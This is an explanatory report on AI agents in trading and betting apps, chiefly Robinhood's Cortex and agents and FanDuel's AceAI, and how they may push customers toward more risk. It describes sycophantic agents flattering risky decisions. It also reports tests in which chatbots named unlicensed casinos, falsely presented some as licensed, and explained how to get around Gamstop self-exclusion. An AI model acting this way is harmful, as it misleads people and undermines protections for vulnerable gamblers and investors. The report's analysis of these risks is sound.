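# AI agents in trading and gambling apps and the risk that they induce customers to take more risk

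## What the products are and how they earn money

Brokerages, crypto exchanges and sportsbooks have begun to put conversational AI agents in their trading and betting apps. These agents are language-model systems that talk with customers and may also suggest, prepare or place trades or bets. Firms offer them as help, so that a customer can ask why a stock fell or which players are injured and get an answer in seconds. Many of these firms also earn more when customers trade or bet more, which raises the question of whether an agent meant to help customers can also lead them to take more risk than they would have taken without it.

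### What an agent does in the app

An agent can inform the customer, for example by explaining what an option is or summing up a company's results. It can also suggest a particular stock or bet, or place the order, perhaps after a last tap from the customer. It may do all three in one conversation. Todd Phillips drew a similar division in *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, a 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank. He wrote that generative AI can serve as an input to a human decision, as a copilot that decides together with a human, or as an agent that decides on a human's behalf. He also warned that developers may design an agent to favour its provider over the customer, even though the word "agent" suggests a legal duty to the customer.

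Phillips sorts systems by who decides, which does not always match what the systems do. An agent may place an order that the customer has fully specified, while an agent that only makes suggestions may influence the decision far more. In practice the roles overlap. Robinhood, a US brokerage app, announced its assistant Cortex in December 2025 as a tool for discussing trading ideas and placing orders, according to Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing*. The sportsbook FanDuel has a betting assistant, AceAI. If a customer asks for five cheap stocks, the list they get is both information and a suggestion. The difference matters legally in the US, where a suggestion can count as a recommendation, meaning a call to action. Under a federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, a broker that makes a recommendation must act in the customer's best interest.

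An agent's persona is the manner that the firm gives it, such as warm, neutral or expert. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. An agent with any persona can be sycophantic or not. If a customer writes that he is certain about one cryptocurrency and wants to put all his savings into it, a sycophantic agent praises his conviction. A warm agent that is not sycophantic might sympathise with his excitement but still point out that he could lose most of the money.

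Apps used design to influence customers' behavior long before they had language models. Gamification is the use of game features, such as points, prizes, badges, leaderboards and celebratory animations, in a product that is not a game. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices against their own interest, such as putting the deposit button on every screen and the withdrawal button three menus deep. Friction is a step, delay or limit that slows a customer before money is at risk, such as a confirmation screen or a waiting period before a higher deposit limit takes effect. Product designers tend to treat friction as a flaw. In its *Q4 and Fiscal Year 2025 Earnings* (2026), FanDuel's owner, Flutter Entertainment, told shareholders that it was investing to make every interaction, from login and payments to live betting, faster and simpler.

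### How the firms earn

Some of a firm's income grows each time a customer trades or bets, and some does not.

| Income | How the firm earns it | Does it rise with trading or betting volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for order flow | A trading firm pays the broker for sending it customers' stock and option orders | Yes |
| Crypto and event-contract fees | The broker or exchange takes a small cut of each trade | Yes |
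| Margin interest | Customers borrow from the broker to buy more than their own money would cover | Only indirectly; it rises with borrowing and interest rates |
| Other interest and securities lending | The broker earns interest on balances and lends out shares | No; it depends on balances, rates and demand for the shares |
| Subscriptions | Customers pay a fixed fee for extra features | No |
| Sportsbook revenue | The operator keeps a share of all stakes | Yes |

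Robinhood earns most of its revenue from transactions. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported $730 million of transaction-based revenue, about 57% of the total, and $456 million of net interest. Other revenue was $88 million and grew mainly because more customers subscribed to its paid tier, Robinhood Gold, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood posts record Revenues of $1.27 billion in Q3 2025*. A year later, transactions brought in $867 million out of $1.424 billion, or about 61%, based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026).

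Options earned $399 million of that $867 million, more than three times the $121 million from ordinary shares. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price until a set date. Some investors use options as insurance, but a customer who buys one to bet on a price can easily lose everything he paid for it. Event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a team winning or a candidate losing, earned $173 million, over six times as much as a year before. They bring brokerage close to sports betting, and the gambling company Flutter has entered the same market with FanDuel Predicts.

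In crypto, this income closely follows trading activity. EconoTimes reported that trading volume in the Robinhood app fell 48% over the year and volume at Bitstamp, the crypto exchange that Robinhood owns, fell 28%. Crypto transaction revenue fell 55%, to $120 million.

*Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026) reports 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September. Transaction revenue for the quarter works out at about $30 per customer. That average includes people who never trade and people who trade all day, so an agent could affect revenue substantially by changing the behaviour of a fairly small group.

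Margin interest can increase a firm's income when customers take more risk, even if they don't trade more. A customer with $10,000 who borrows another $5,000, buys shares once and never trades again brings in no further transaction revenue. But he pays interest every month, and a 20% fall in the shares costs him 30% of his own money. The 5.2 million Gold subscribers pay the same fee whether they trade or not, so a firm that sells its agent through a subscription has less need to turn each chat into a trade, though it still earns money on any trades that follow.

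A sportsbook's revenue is the total amount staked multiplied by its hold, the share of stakes that the operator keeps. In the last quarter of 2025, FanDuel's customers staked $16.864 billion, and Flutter Entertainment reported a net revenue margin of 8.9%, or $1.497 billion in sportsbook revenue. The company expected a "structural" margin of 15.5% from its odds and mix of bets. Promotions such as free bets reduced that by 5.8 percentage points, and results that happened to favour customers reduced it by another 0.8.

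Stakes grew by only 3% from the same quarter of 2024, but revenue grew by 35%. Most of the difference was due to luck, because results had gone much more heavily against the bookmaker a year earlier. The structural margin also rose by 0.9 percentage points, which Flutter attributed to parlays, single bets on several outcomes that pay only if all of them happen. An agent that moved customers towards bets with a higher margin would raise revenue even if customers staked no more money.

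*Sports Wagering Quarterly Report Q2 2025* (2025), which FanDuel's rival DraftKings prepared for the Massachusetts regulator, shows the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. DraftKings kept 11.3% of stakes as revenue in April, 12.8% in May and 12.0% in June. Dividing revenue by these percentages gives stakes of roughly $342 million in April and $331 million in May. DraftKings' revenue was $3.8 million higher in May than in April, although customers bet slightly less.

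An agent that made customers lose quickly could cost a sportsbook money. Flutter told investors that very high margins late in 2025 left customers less engaged in early 2026, as people who had lost for weeks bet less and some left. The company calls this an unfavourable "recycling" effect, because customers had fewer winnings to stake again. This incentive to avoid rapid losses gives customers only limited protection, since a customer who loses slowly for years is still worth a great deal to a sportsbook.

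Revenue of this kind gives a firm a motive to get customers to take more risk, but the motive is not evidence that its agent has any effect on them. An agent can also increase risk-taking without the firm intending it. If engineers tune an agent on how many customers trade after a chat, they will tend to keep whatever produces trades, including behaviour that nobody at the firm asked for.

### Measuring induced risk-taking

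Induced risk-taking is the extra risk a customer takes because of the agent, compared with what the same customer would take without it. Nobody can observe one person both with and without the agent at the same moment. Researchers instead assign people at random to two groups, give the agent to one, and compare the averages:

induced risk-taking = average risk with the agent − average risk without it

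Suppose an app gives an agent to 1,000 of its customers, chosen at random from a group of 2,000 who each have $10,000 in savings. If the customers without the agent put an average of 30% of their savings into a risky fund and those with it put in 36%, the agent has induced customers to put in an extra 6 percentage points, or $600 each on average. If the fund's yearly return has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) of 15% and the rest of the savings stays in cash, the typical yearly swing in a customer's savings rises from about $450 to about $540.

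The strength of the evidence from a 6-point gap depends on the size of the groups. If individual shares vary by about 25 points around their group's average, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1 point between groups of 1,000, so 6 points is a clear result. With 50 people in each group, chance would produce a gap of about 5 points, so 6 points would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

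Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead. If customers who choose to use the agent hold 45% in the risky fund and everyone else holds 30%, but the users already held 43% before the agent existed, nearly all of the gap comes from who chose to use it. Comparing the same customers before and after a launch is not much more reliable, because other events also affect trading. Reuters reported in *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*, published by KSL, that tensions in the Middle East rattled markets in the third quarter of 2026 and spurred trading on brokerage platforms. A firm that launched an agent that summer could have attributed the extra trading to the agent. With random assignment, the news affects both groups, so its effect cancels out when they are compared.

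An average can hide how a change is spread across customers. The 6-point increase might come from every customer adding a little, or from 100 customers going from 30% to 90% while the other 900 change nothing. The average is 36% in both cases, but in the second, 100 people may be in serious trouble.

A trial that compares a warm agent with a neutral one measures only what the persona adds. It could find no difference even if both agents lead people to take much more risk than they would in an app with no agent. For betting, the amount staked, the money deposited, and the expected loss (the stake times the hold on the bets the customer picks) are better measures than the share of savings in a risky asset.

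Taking more risk is not always harmful. If cash earns 2% a year, a 35-year-old who keeps all her savings of $10,000 in cash will have about $18,100 after thirty years. If she instead puts $4,000 of it in a broad stock fund that averages 6% a year, she will have about $33,800. A trial would count an agent that persuaded her to buy the fund as inducing risk-taking, though she might well be better off. The same shift would be a bad idea for someone who will soon need the money for rent, and so would putting the $4,000 into options that expire within days. A trial therefore has to record what people bought and what they could afford to lose, as well as how much risk they added.

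This defence is weaker for betting, because the average customer loses money however long they keep betting. At a hold of 12%, a customer who stakes $100 a week loses $12 a week on average, and one who raises the stake to $150 loses $18. The extra $6 may still be a fair price for an evening's entertainment, if the customer would have chosen to pay it.

### Four routes to more risk

An agent could raise risk in at least four ways.

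1. Persuasion for the firm's product. The agent argues for something that earns the firm more, and the customer buys it or stakes more on it than he had planned.
2. Agreement with the customer's own impulse. The customer arrives with a risky idea, and the agent endorses it where a more candid adviser would have raised a doubt.
3. Removal of friction. The agent turns a vague wish into a finished order within one exchange, so that the pauses in which the customer might have thought better of it disappear.
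4. Personal timing of prompts. The agent, or the system behind it, draws on the customer's history to choose the moment when he is most likely to act, such as just after a loss or just before a match.

A trial that only switches the agent on and off cannot separate these routes. To separate them, researchers have to vary one thing at a time. For example, they could present the same facts through a warm agent and a neutral one, or the same suggestion with and without a button that places the order.

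## Robinhood's AI assistant and agents in brokerage and crypto apps

Robinhood's customers can use two kinds of conversational AI agent. Cortex is an assistant in the app that answers questions and prepares orders for the customer to submit. Agentic Trading, which began in May 2026, lets an AI agent place orders itself from a separate account. Several other brokerages and at least one large crypto exchange, Coinbase, offer similar services.

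### What Cortex can see and do

Cortex can look up a customer's holdings, what he paid for them, his recent trades and how much he can still spend. The customer can ask, by text or voice, how his portfolio is doing or which large companies look cheap relative to their profits. When Robinhood (2025) announced the current version, it promised answers based on live market data and research that Wall Street firms use. According to Robinhood's help page, Cortex cannot search the open web or social media, which should keep out at least some of the rumours on Reddit and X.

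Robinhood does not allow Cortex to recommend buying or selling, or to predict prices. Cortex also cannot change account details or submit a trade. According to Robinhood's help page, if a customer asks to buy ten shares, Cortex fills in the order, and the customer reviews and submits it. But the disclosure at the foot of the page describes Cortex as able to "execute certain transactions". The instructions are more specific than the disclosure, so the customer probably does have to submit the trade.

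Robinhood's 2025 announcement described Cortex as "designed to remove the friction between idea and action". A customer who once had to find the share, choose an order type and enter an amount can now type one sentence and tap once, and that tap is most of the friction that remains.

Only subscribers to Robinhood Gold, which costs $5 a month, can use Cortex. Gold had about 5 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. That is about 17% of customers, and the number who use Cortex must be lower. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood (2026) reported the number of Gold subscribers but not of Cortex users. About 40% of new customers joined Gold that quarter, compared with 17% of all customers, so new customers are more likely than established ones to have access to Cortex.

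### From a question to an order

The first version of Cortex, from early 2026, divided questions among about ten specialised agents, such as one for accounts and one for research. *Robinhood Cortex* (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026), an engineering post from that August, explains why Robinhood replaced it. A request for news about a customer's three largest holdings needed both the account agent and the research agent, and each change to the app meant updating ten sets of instructions. Cortex now uses one language model with many software tools.

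The engineers' main example is a customer who asks which covered calls he could sell and how much he could earn from them. In a covered call, someone who owns shares sells another person the right to buy them at a set price, called the strike, until a set date. The seller keeps the payment whether or not the buyer uses that right. Cortex handles the customer's question roughly as follows.

1. A faster model screens the question while the main model starts work. If the screen finds a problem, the app cancels the answer and declines.
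2. The main model receives about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of standing instructions. They cover its identity, its principles and its compliance rules, with 40 worked examples. It also receives the earlier conversation, including everything it looked up.
3. The model uses its tools to find which shares the customer owns and which options exist on them. It reads the results and decides whether to look up anything else. For exact sums it can query a small database.
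4. A second screen checks each block of the answer before the customer sees it.
5. The app displays the answer, sometimes with a follow-up question that the customer can tap.
6. If he wants to trade, Cortex can draft the order or, for more complex trades, link him to the right screen. He submits it himself.

Dubovitskiy and colleagues don't list what the two screens block, so it is unclear whether Cortex would treat a customer who wants to win back last week's losses differently from one who is planning for retirement. The engineers can also add small corrections quickly, for example after a stock split, without changing the rest of the system. They could presumably add a warning the same way about a share that customers were rushing to buy.

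Suppose the customer owns 100 shares at $50 and sells a call with a strike of $52 for $1 a share. He receives $100. If the shares rise to $60, he has to sell them at $52 and makes $300 in total, instead of the $1,000 he would have made without the call. If they fall to $40, he loses $900 instead of $1,000. An answer of "$100" to his question about earnings would be correct but would leave out most of what he needs to know.

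Selling the call slightly reduces any loss for a customer who already owns the shares. But a customer who has $5,000 in cash and buys the shares only because the $100 looked like easy income takes on a possible loss of $4,900. Counting options trades would not distinguish between these two customers.

### Agents that place the trades

Agentic Trading, which Robinhood (2026) launched on 27 May, can place orders itself, whereas Cortex stops before that step. A customer connects an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' software. The customer then opens a separate account and deposits money for the agent to trade with.

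The main safeguard is that the agent trades in a separate account. An agent that misreads an instruction can lose what is in that account, but it can't sell the customer's other investments. The customer gets a notification for every trade, can watch a live feed of the agent's activity, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. These controls help most when trading is slow, because a busy customer may not see the notifications until the agent has made several trades.

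According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, not just the one it trades in. This lets it check whether a new purchase would duplicate something he already owns, and see how much more money he could move into the trading account. A customer who has just lost his first $1,000 might well ask it whether to add another.

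With outside agents, it is less certain that the customer will approve each trade. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. A careful agent would simulate the order first, show the customer the warnings and wait for approval. But an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. In a November 2026 guide, the comparison site Finder noted that Robinhood was still rolling out its own approval setting for outside agents.

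Robinhood holds customers responsible for every trade, including those an agent makes by mistake. It says it does not supervise or audit outside agents, but in a dispute its support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. The firm can earn money on mistaken trades as well as sensible ones, so its main reasons to prevent mistakes are to protect its reputation, keep customers and avoid attracting regulators.

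At launch, agents could trade only shares. Robinhood had added options and crypto by the end of July. According to Finder, agents still could not lend crypto or place orders that combine several options, and customers in New York and some other states could not use them for crypto at all. Futures and event contracts were still to come. Even so, adding options had greatly widened the range of possible losses.

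In September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up inside the app without connecting anything. They name the agent, open a separate account and choose a model. The agent needs approval for each trade by default, but customers can turn this off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choices were two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. One of the OpenAI models was free until the end of the year, and customers would pay for the other two based on usage.

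Robinhood also plans a feature named Loops, which will let an agent research and trade repeatedly, including overnight. In late October, *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for these agents, still described Loops as coming soon. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* gives some idea of how far such automation could go. The agreement applied to employees testing an early version, not to customers, and allowed automatic tasks to run as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day. Employees who turned approvals off accepted that they might not see prices or disclosures before a trade, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law".

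The three arrangements leave different decisions to the customer.

| Product | Role | Persona | Confirmation | How Robinhood earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Answers questions and drafts orders | Robinhood sets it and describes Cortex as a "copilot" | The customer submits each order | Gold subscriptions, and any trades that follow |
| Robinhood Agents | Research, strategies and trades | The customer names the agent and chooses the model | Approval on by default, but optional | Trades; customers also pay to use most models |
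| Outside agents | Research, strategies and trades | Depends on the outside model and the customer's instructions | Depends on the agent's settings; Robinhood's approval setting is not yet available to everyone | Trades |

Whether warm agents increase risk-taking depends partly on who sets their persona. Robinhood can decide how Cortex talks, but if a customer connects ChatGPT, its manner is set by OpenAI and any instructions the customer has added. OpenAI does not collect Robinhood's revenue from the resulting trades, so it has less reason to make the agent encourage them. An outside agent may still be sycophantic.

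### When an answer becomes a suggestion

Robinhood bars Cortex from recommending trades, but the covered-call example shows how an answer can come close to a recommendation. After the customer chose the strategy, Cortex selected which options to show him and, according to the engineers, included only those with the nearest strikes. He could have asked about the others, since the data were already in the system's memory, but many people will pick from what is on the screen.

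A stock search leaves more of the decision with the customer. If he asks for large companies with low prices relative to earnings, Cortex shows its criteria with the list, so he can see why each company is there and change the criteria. A less specific request, such as one for "good dividend stocks", leaves more of the choice to the model, because it also selects the criteria for "good".

Customers using Agentic Trading can let an agent choose all the stocks. One of Robinhood's sample prompts is for building a portfolio of "little-known tickers" across the AI supply chain. The customer supplies the theme, and the agent selects the companies and can buy them. Robinhood says its examples are not recommendations, but this one still introduces the idea of buying obscure companies in one fashionable industry to people who may be looking for something to try.

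Roberts reported Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is much like one who asked the internet or a friend. The comparison works fairly well for a general question about bonds, but less well when the agent knows what the customer owns and can place the order, and when the company hosting it earns money from the trade. Whether such a suggestion counts as a recommendation under US law is a separate question.

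### Other brokerages and Coinbase

Roberts wrote that the brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents through MCP. Coinbase then supplies access to the market, while another company's model talks with the customer. An exchange that collects a fee on each trade earns more when an agent trades more, whoever made the agent.

Finder described Public differently, as a broker that keeps AI inside its own app. Both descriptions may be correct, since Robinhood offers both arrangements. The difference matters to customers because a broker that builds its own agent controls the persona, the prompts and the approval screens.

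Webull, another US brokerage, accepts outside agents and lets them trade futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents can't yet do. SoFi's Composer tool is more limited. It carries out a strategy that the customer has reviewed in advance, so an agent doesn't make new decisions while the market is falling. Finder suggested that more cautious investors might prefer it. A fixed strategy can still be very risky, but the customer has had a chance to read it while calm.

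### Discipline and research

Robinhood argues that its agents give ordinary investors tools that only hedge funds and banks used to have. Its examples include an agent that checks whether a portfolio depends too heavily on one industry, and another that keeps two shares at 20% and 80% of an account. If a customer had $200 in the first share and $800 in the second, and the first doubled, the agent would sell $160 of it to restore the balance. Many people find it hard to sell a share that has just doubled, so in this case the agent would add some discipline and reduce risk.

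Another of Robinhood's examples is a rule to buy $100 of a share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. In a month with eight such days, the agent would put $800 into one company's falling shares. It would apply this rule as consistently as the rebalancing rule. Automation can stop a customer from abandoning a good plan in a panic, but it can also continue a bad plan that fear would have led him to stop.

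The research may have similar problems. Robinhood suggests that active traders test a strategy on past prices before using it. With an agent, a customer could easily test a hundred strategies in an afternoon. If all hundred are worthless and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking good by luck, about five will look good. A customer who sees only the best of them may stake more on it than he would have on a hunch. Professional researchers have ways to correct for this problem, and an agent could apply them too if instructed to.

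Data subscriptions add another cost. Robinhood's September announcement included Agent Apps, which supply agents with outside data for $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. The most expensive app with a published price helps customers find options trades, and an $8 app looks for shares that are gaining attention on social media, information Cortex doesn't have. In July, agentic accounts held about $1,000 on average. At that size, a $30 subscription costs 36% of the account a year. To earn that back, a customer has to deposit more or aim for returns that only very risky trades can offer.

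An agent that checks company accounts and warns about concentrated holdings could still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise trade on tips from strangers. Robinhood supports its case with examples and statements from executives, but it has not presented a comparison between customers who received an agent and similar customers who did not.

### What is known about users' trading

The number of agentic accounts has grown quickly. The Information reported more than 70,000 by early July, and Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 at the end of that month, holding over $100 million in total. By late September there were more than 150,000. Finder's November guide reports about 200,000 customers and over $1.6 billion of trades since the launch, or roughly $8,000 per customer. By comparison, all Robinhood customers traded $956 billion of shares in the second quarter alone.

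Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described these as transactions, but Robinhood's wording covers any use of a tool, including looking up a price. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses per account per day, most of which are probably lookups.

A rough comparison suggests that customers may trade more, relative to their balances, in agentic accounts than elsewhere on Robinhood. If the average agentic account still held about $1,000 in the autumn, customers had traded around eight times their balance in five months or less. Across Robinhood, share trading in the second quarter came to about 2.6 times total customer assets, which is a little over four times in five months at the same pace. But if the average agentic account had grown to $2,000, the two rates would be almost equal. The agents' total may also include options and crypto,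 while the platform figure covers only shares.

Even a well-established difference would not show that the agents caused it. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that customers were mostly experimenting. Some used the accounts mainly for research, while others compared an agent's results with their own or had several agents compete. Customers who run such contests were probably keen traders already. They may also have moved trades from their main accounts without trading more overall.

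These totals don't include customers' returns, how often a typical user trades, or how the same people traded before they had an agent. Robinhood has the records to work these out. It could also use the gradual release of approvals for outside agents as a test, by giving the setting first to a random half of customers and comparing how much the two groups traded and lost.

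## FanDuel's AceAI and other betting assistants

AceAI is a conversational AI agent in FanDuel's sportsbook app. It answers questions about players and teams, and it builds bets for customers to place. FanDuel developed it because customers were leaving the app to look things up on Google or TikTok, getting distracted and not coming back to bet, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Betting Assistant for Sports Wagering Platform* (2025), a summary of a talk by FanDuel and its cloud supplier, AWS. AceAI lets customers research and prepare a bet in one conversation, as Robinhood's Cortex does for trades.

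### From a question to a bet

FanDuel first gave AceAI to a small group of customers, then extended it one sport and one state at a time during 2025, according to ZenML. Customers can ask how many points LeBron James scored in his last three basketball games. They can also ask for a parlay in which the American football player Lamar Jackson scores a touchdown and the basketball player Jayson Tatum makes at least six assists, and AceAI assembles it, Daily Racing Form reported.

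ZenML's account of the system gives roughly these steps.

1. A language model works out what the customer wants, such as a statistic or a bet.
2. The software fetches the relevant statistics or available bets from FanDuel's own data. It also retrieves the customer's earlier messages, so that "create a parlay for him" makes sense after a question about one player.
3. The model writes an answer, or the system puts the bet together.
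4. The customer decides whether to place it.

Many customers type single words, as they would in a search engine. If someone types only "bets", AceAI asks which sport, game and player. During live games, when odds change by the second, it offers single bets instead of parlays.

FanDuel doesn't regard AceAI as a recommender, because it doesn't propose bets unprompted. This distinguishes it from the promotions described in ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026), which covers a proposed class action accusing DraftKings of using AI to target gamblers. But if a customer starts with "bets" and ends with a wager on one player's assists, AceAI has given them considerable help in choosing it.

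FanDuel judges AceAI partly by how often customers use it, where they drop out, how many bets they abandon, how long a bet takes to build and how satisfied customers say they are. None of the measures ZenML lists concerns deposits or losses, so a change that led more people to finish their bets would look like an improvement even if those people could not afford the bets.

Customers had sent AceAI 158,000 queries by the time FanDuel added soccer for the 2026 World Cup, according to Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries*. Even if every query had led to a bet, the total would have been only about 1% of the 16.6 million bets FanDuel took on the day of the 2025 Super Bowl. FanDuel has not disclosed how many queries led to bets. Hello Rookie, which promotes sportsbooks' sign-up offers, assumes that customers who use the tool feel more confident and bet more, but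 gives no data for this. *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026) describes more AI research tools that FanDuel released in September together with a loyalty programme.

### The arithmetic of parlays

Suppose a bet has an even chance of winning. At fair odds, a winning $20 bet would return $40, including the stake. A sportsbook with a 4.5% hold would return $38.20 for a win, so the customer gets back $19.10 on average, a loss of 90 cents.

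A parlay works as if the customer put the whole payout from each bet on the next one, so the sportsbook takes its cut every time. With four independent bets, the customer gets back 0.955 × 0.955 × 0.955 × 0.955 of his stake on average, or about 83.2%:

hold on four bets = 1 − 0.955⁴ ≈ 16.8%

On $20, the expected loss is now $3.36.

| Bets combined | Chance of winning | Payout on $20 | Hold | Expected loss on $20 |
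|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $38.20 | 4.5% | $0.90 |
| 2 | 25% | $72.96 | 8.8% | $1.76 |
| 4 | 6.25% | $266.17 | 16.8% | $3.36 |
| 6 | 1.6% | $971.02 | 24.1% | $4.83 |

A payout of $266 for $20 looks generous, and few customers will work out that fair odds would pay $320.

Whether a parlay costs the customer more depends on what he would have done otherwise. Four separate $20 bets lose $3.60 on average, slightly more than one $20 parlay. But if he would otherwise have placed a single $20 bet, the parlay nearly quadruples his expected loss. Parlays also make his results much more erratic. A customer who places one such parlay in each of the 18 weeks of the NFL regular season loses about $61 on average, compared with $16 on single bets, and has a 31% chance of never winning. Losing runs like that can also drive customers away, as Flutter found in late 2025.

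The formula assumes that the bets are independent, but many popular parlays combine events from the same match. If Lionel Messi scores, Argentina is more likely to win, so a sportsbook that multiplied the two payouts would pay too much. Sportsbooks set a special price for the combination instead. The hold may be higher or lower than the formula gives, and the customer has no easy way to check it.

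An assistant can raise customers' losses without persuading them to bet differently. ZenML reports that researching and building a complicated parlay could take hours, and that AceAI cut this to seconds. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers with $20 each to bet, 600 want a single bet and place it. The other 400 want a four-bet parlay, but half give up because it takes too long. The group's expected loss is about $1,213. If an assistant lets all 400 finish, the expected loss rises 55%, to about $1,886, although every customer wanted the same bet as before.

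The 200 extra customers may be glad of the help. But some of those who gave up may have had second thoughts while researching their bets, and AceAI leaves them less time to reconsider. By the same arithmetic, AceAI's refusal to build parlays during live games probably lowers the expected loss on each bet, although FanDuel's reason was that prices change too fast. Customers could still lose more money overall if they respond by placing many quick single bets.

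### Chatbots that sell tips

Independent tipping services also use chatbots, but most don't take bets themselves. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several. MonsterGPT, which costs $77 a month, gathers sports data from the web, uses its owner's algorithm to predict winners and adjusts its analysis to the customer's past bets. Rithmm, which starts at $30 a month, lets customers build their own prediction models without writing code.

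A subscription seller gains nothing directly when a customer loses a bet, so in principle it could tell him that nothing is worth betting on this weekend, which a sportsbook has less reason to do. But it needs him to believe that its predictions work, and he may well cancel if it keeps telling him not to bet. The fee is also large for a casual bettor. Someone who stakes $100 a week on single bets loses about $19.50 a month at a 4.5% hold, so a $77 subscription costs him about four times as much as the betting. To recover the fee, he needs exceptionally good tips or much larger stakes.

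Other services earn referral fees from sportsbooks, either for each new customer or as a share of what that customer loses. A service paid a share of losses has much the same interest as the sportsbook, and the customer may not know about the arrangement. A chatbot can also take the customer to the sportsbook very quickly. Playbook, a tool from the betting-media company Action, turns a pick into a link that opens a completed bet slip for the customer to review, according to RotoGrinders' *AI Sports Betting in 2026*. It can also suggest parlays.

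A few companies have gone further and let agents place the bets. Sire's agents bet from a crypto wallet during matches, and customers buy shares in the pooled results. The blockchain company Zilliqa abandoned its horse-racing agent, Ava, because coordinating the agent, the wallets and the betting sites took too long.

Professional gamblers are enthusiastic about general-purpose AI, mostly as a research tool. In *Two Kinds Of Bettors* (Edelstein, 2026), Justin Herzig, who runs a prediction-market tool, said he had used AI to test a theory about golf on nearly 120,000 rounds by more than 1,800 players. He found a signal in 5% to 8% of players. The signal may be real, but as with trading strategies tested on past prices, some of it could be luck, depending on how strict his test was. Another professional, Jack Andrews, advised treating AI as an intern and giving it only problems where the user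 already knows roughly what the answer should look like, but most of AceAI's customers probably don't know that.

### What general-purpose chatbots recommend

Customers can also ask ChatGPT or Gemini about betting instead of using a betting app. Most published gambling tests of these chatbots check whether they send people to unlicensed casinos, which may lack the protections that the law requires of licensed ones.

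In August and September 2026, researchers at XY Legal Solutions put Dutch-language questions to ten assistants. Evans (2026), in *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved*, lists them as ChatGPT, Google AI Mode, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Meta AI. Over nine questions, every assistant named at least one casino without a Dutch licence, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos*. Three assistants presented such casinos as legal or implied that the Dutch regulator, the KSA, had approved them, as *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (2026) also reported.

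The finding that all ten assistants named at least one unlicensed casino does not show how often they did so. If each assistant was asked each of the nine questions once, there were 90 answers, and anywhere from 10 to all 90 could have named an unlicensed casino. The study came from KVA, a quality mark for gambling affiliates (websites that earn money by referring customers to casinos). Chatbots compete with those websites for visitors, so KVA's members stand to gain from the finding. The three false claims of legality are more worrying, because they would mislead a customer who is trying to stay with licensed casinos.

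The journalism group Investigate Europe tested chatbots in ten countries over two weeks. Meta AI recommended unlicensed casinos in response to 27 of 30 prompts, Gemini in response to 26 and ChatGPT in response to 22, according to the website AlienWP. The prompts asked about topics such as bonuses, anonymous sites and ways around self-exclusion schemes, which let people bar themselves from gambling, so these rates of 73% to 90% don't apply to ordinary gambling questions. The chatbots gave advice on bypassing Gamstop, the British self-exclusion scheme.

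Someone who asks how to get around Gamstop is close to disclosing a gambling problem, because Gamstop only blocks people who have barred themselves. Also in March 2026, The Guardian reported that five chatbots readily listed unlicensed casinos and that some explained how to avoid checks meant for vulnerable people. Only two told users where to get help, according to *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026), a summary by the British Christian charity CARE. The two investigations are so similar that they may share some tests.

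A stricter test of these assistants would have the user say that he has a gambling problem and then, a few messages later, ask for a bet. Before such assistants became common, Dutch researchers ran a similar test on online casinos, using mystery shoppers who posed as problem gamblers. Of the 23 casinos, 17 directed the shoppers to promotions instead of offering help, according to NL Times' *Study* (2024).

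These results reveal little about AceAI, because it draws on FanDuel's own bets and there is no obvious reason for it to name another casino. They suggest that a chatbot can give harmful gambling advice even when its operator earns nothing from the bet. *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT* (Noeken, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not allow gambling ads when it brought advertising in ChatGPT to the Netherlands in August 2026. ChatGPT was nevertheless among the ten assistants that named unlicensed casinos. None of these tests measured whether anyone gambled more after reading the answers.

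### Explaining odds and directing people to help

Operators argue that assistants can help customers make better-informed bets. Jon Sadow, the FanDuel vice president who led AceAI's development, said that the company could give customers data that "empower them to make educated decisions". So far, FanDuel's examples are mostly about players' form. Knowing that a player has averaged 27 points helps customers only if the odds don't already reflect it. Showing customers the hold on their parlay next to the hold on a single bet would be more useful, and FanDuel has the data to calculate it.

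An assistant could also help customers set limits. FanDuel offers limits on deposits, losses, stakes and time, but few people use them. FanDuel (2026) told the Massachusetts regulator that 4.5% of customers used deposit limits and 0.6% used wager limits, while 41.9% used My Spend, a page that shows their betting history. AceAI could offer a limit in one sentence when customers check their spending, so they wouldn't have to search through menus.

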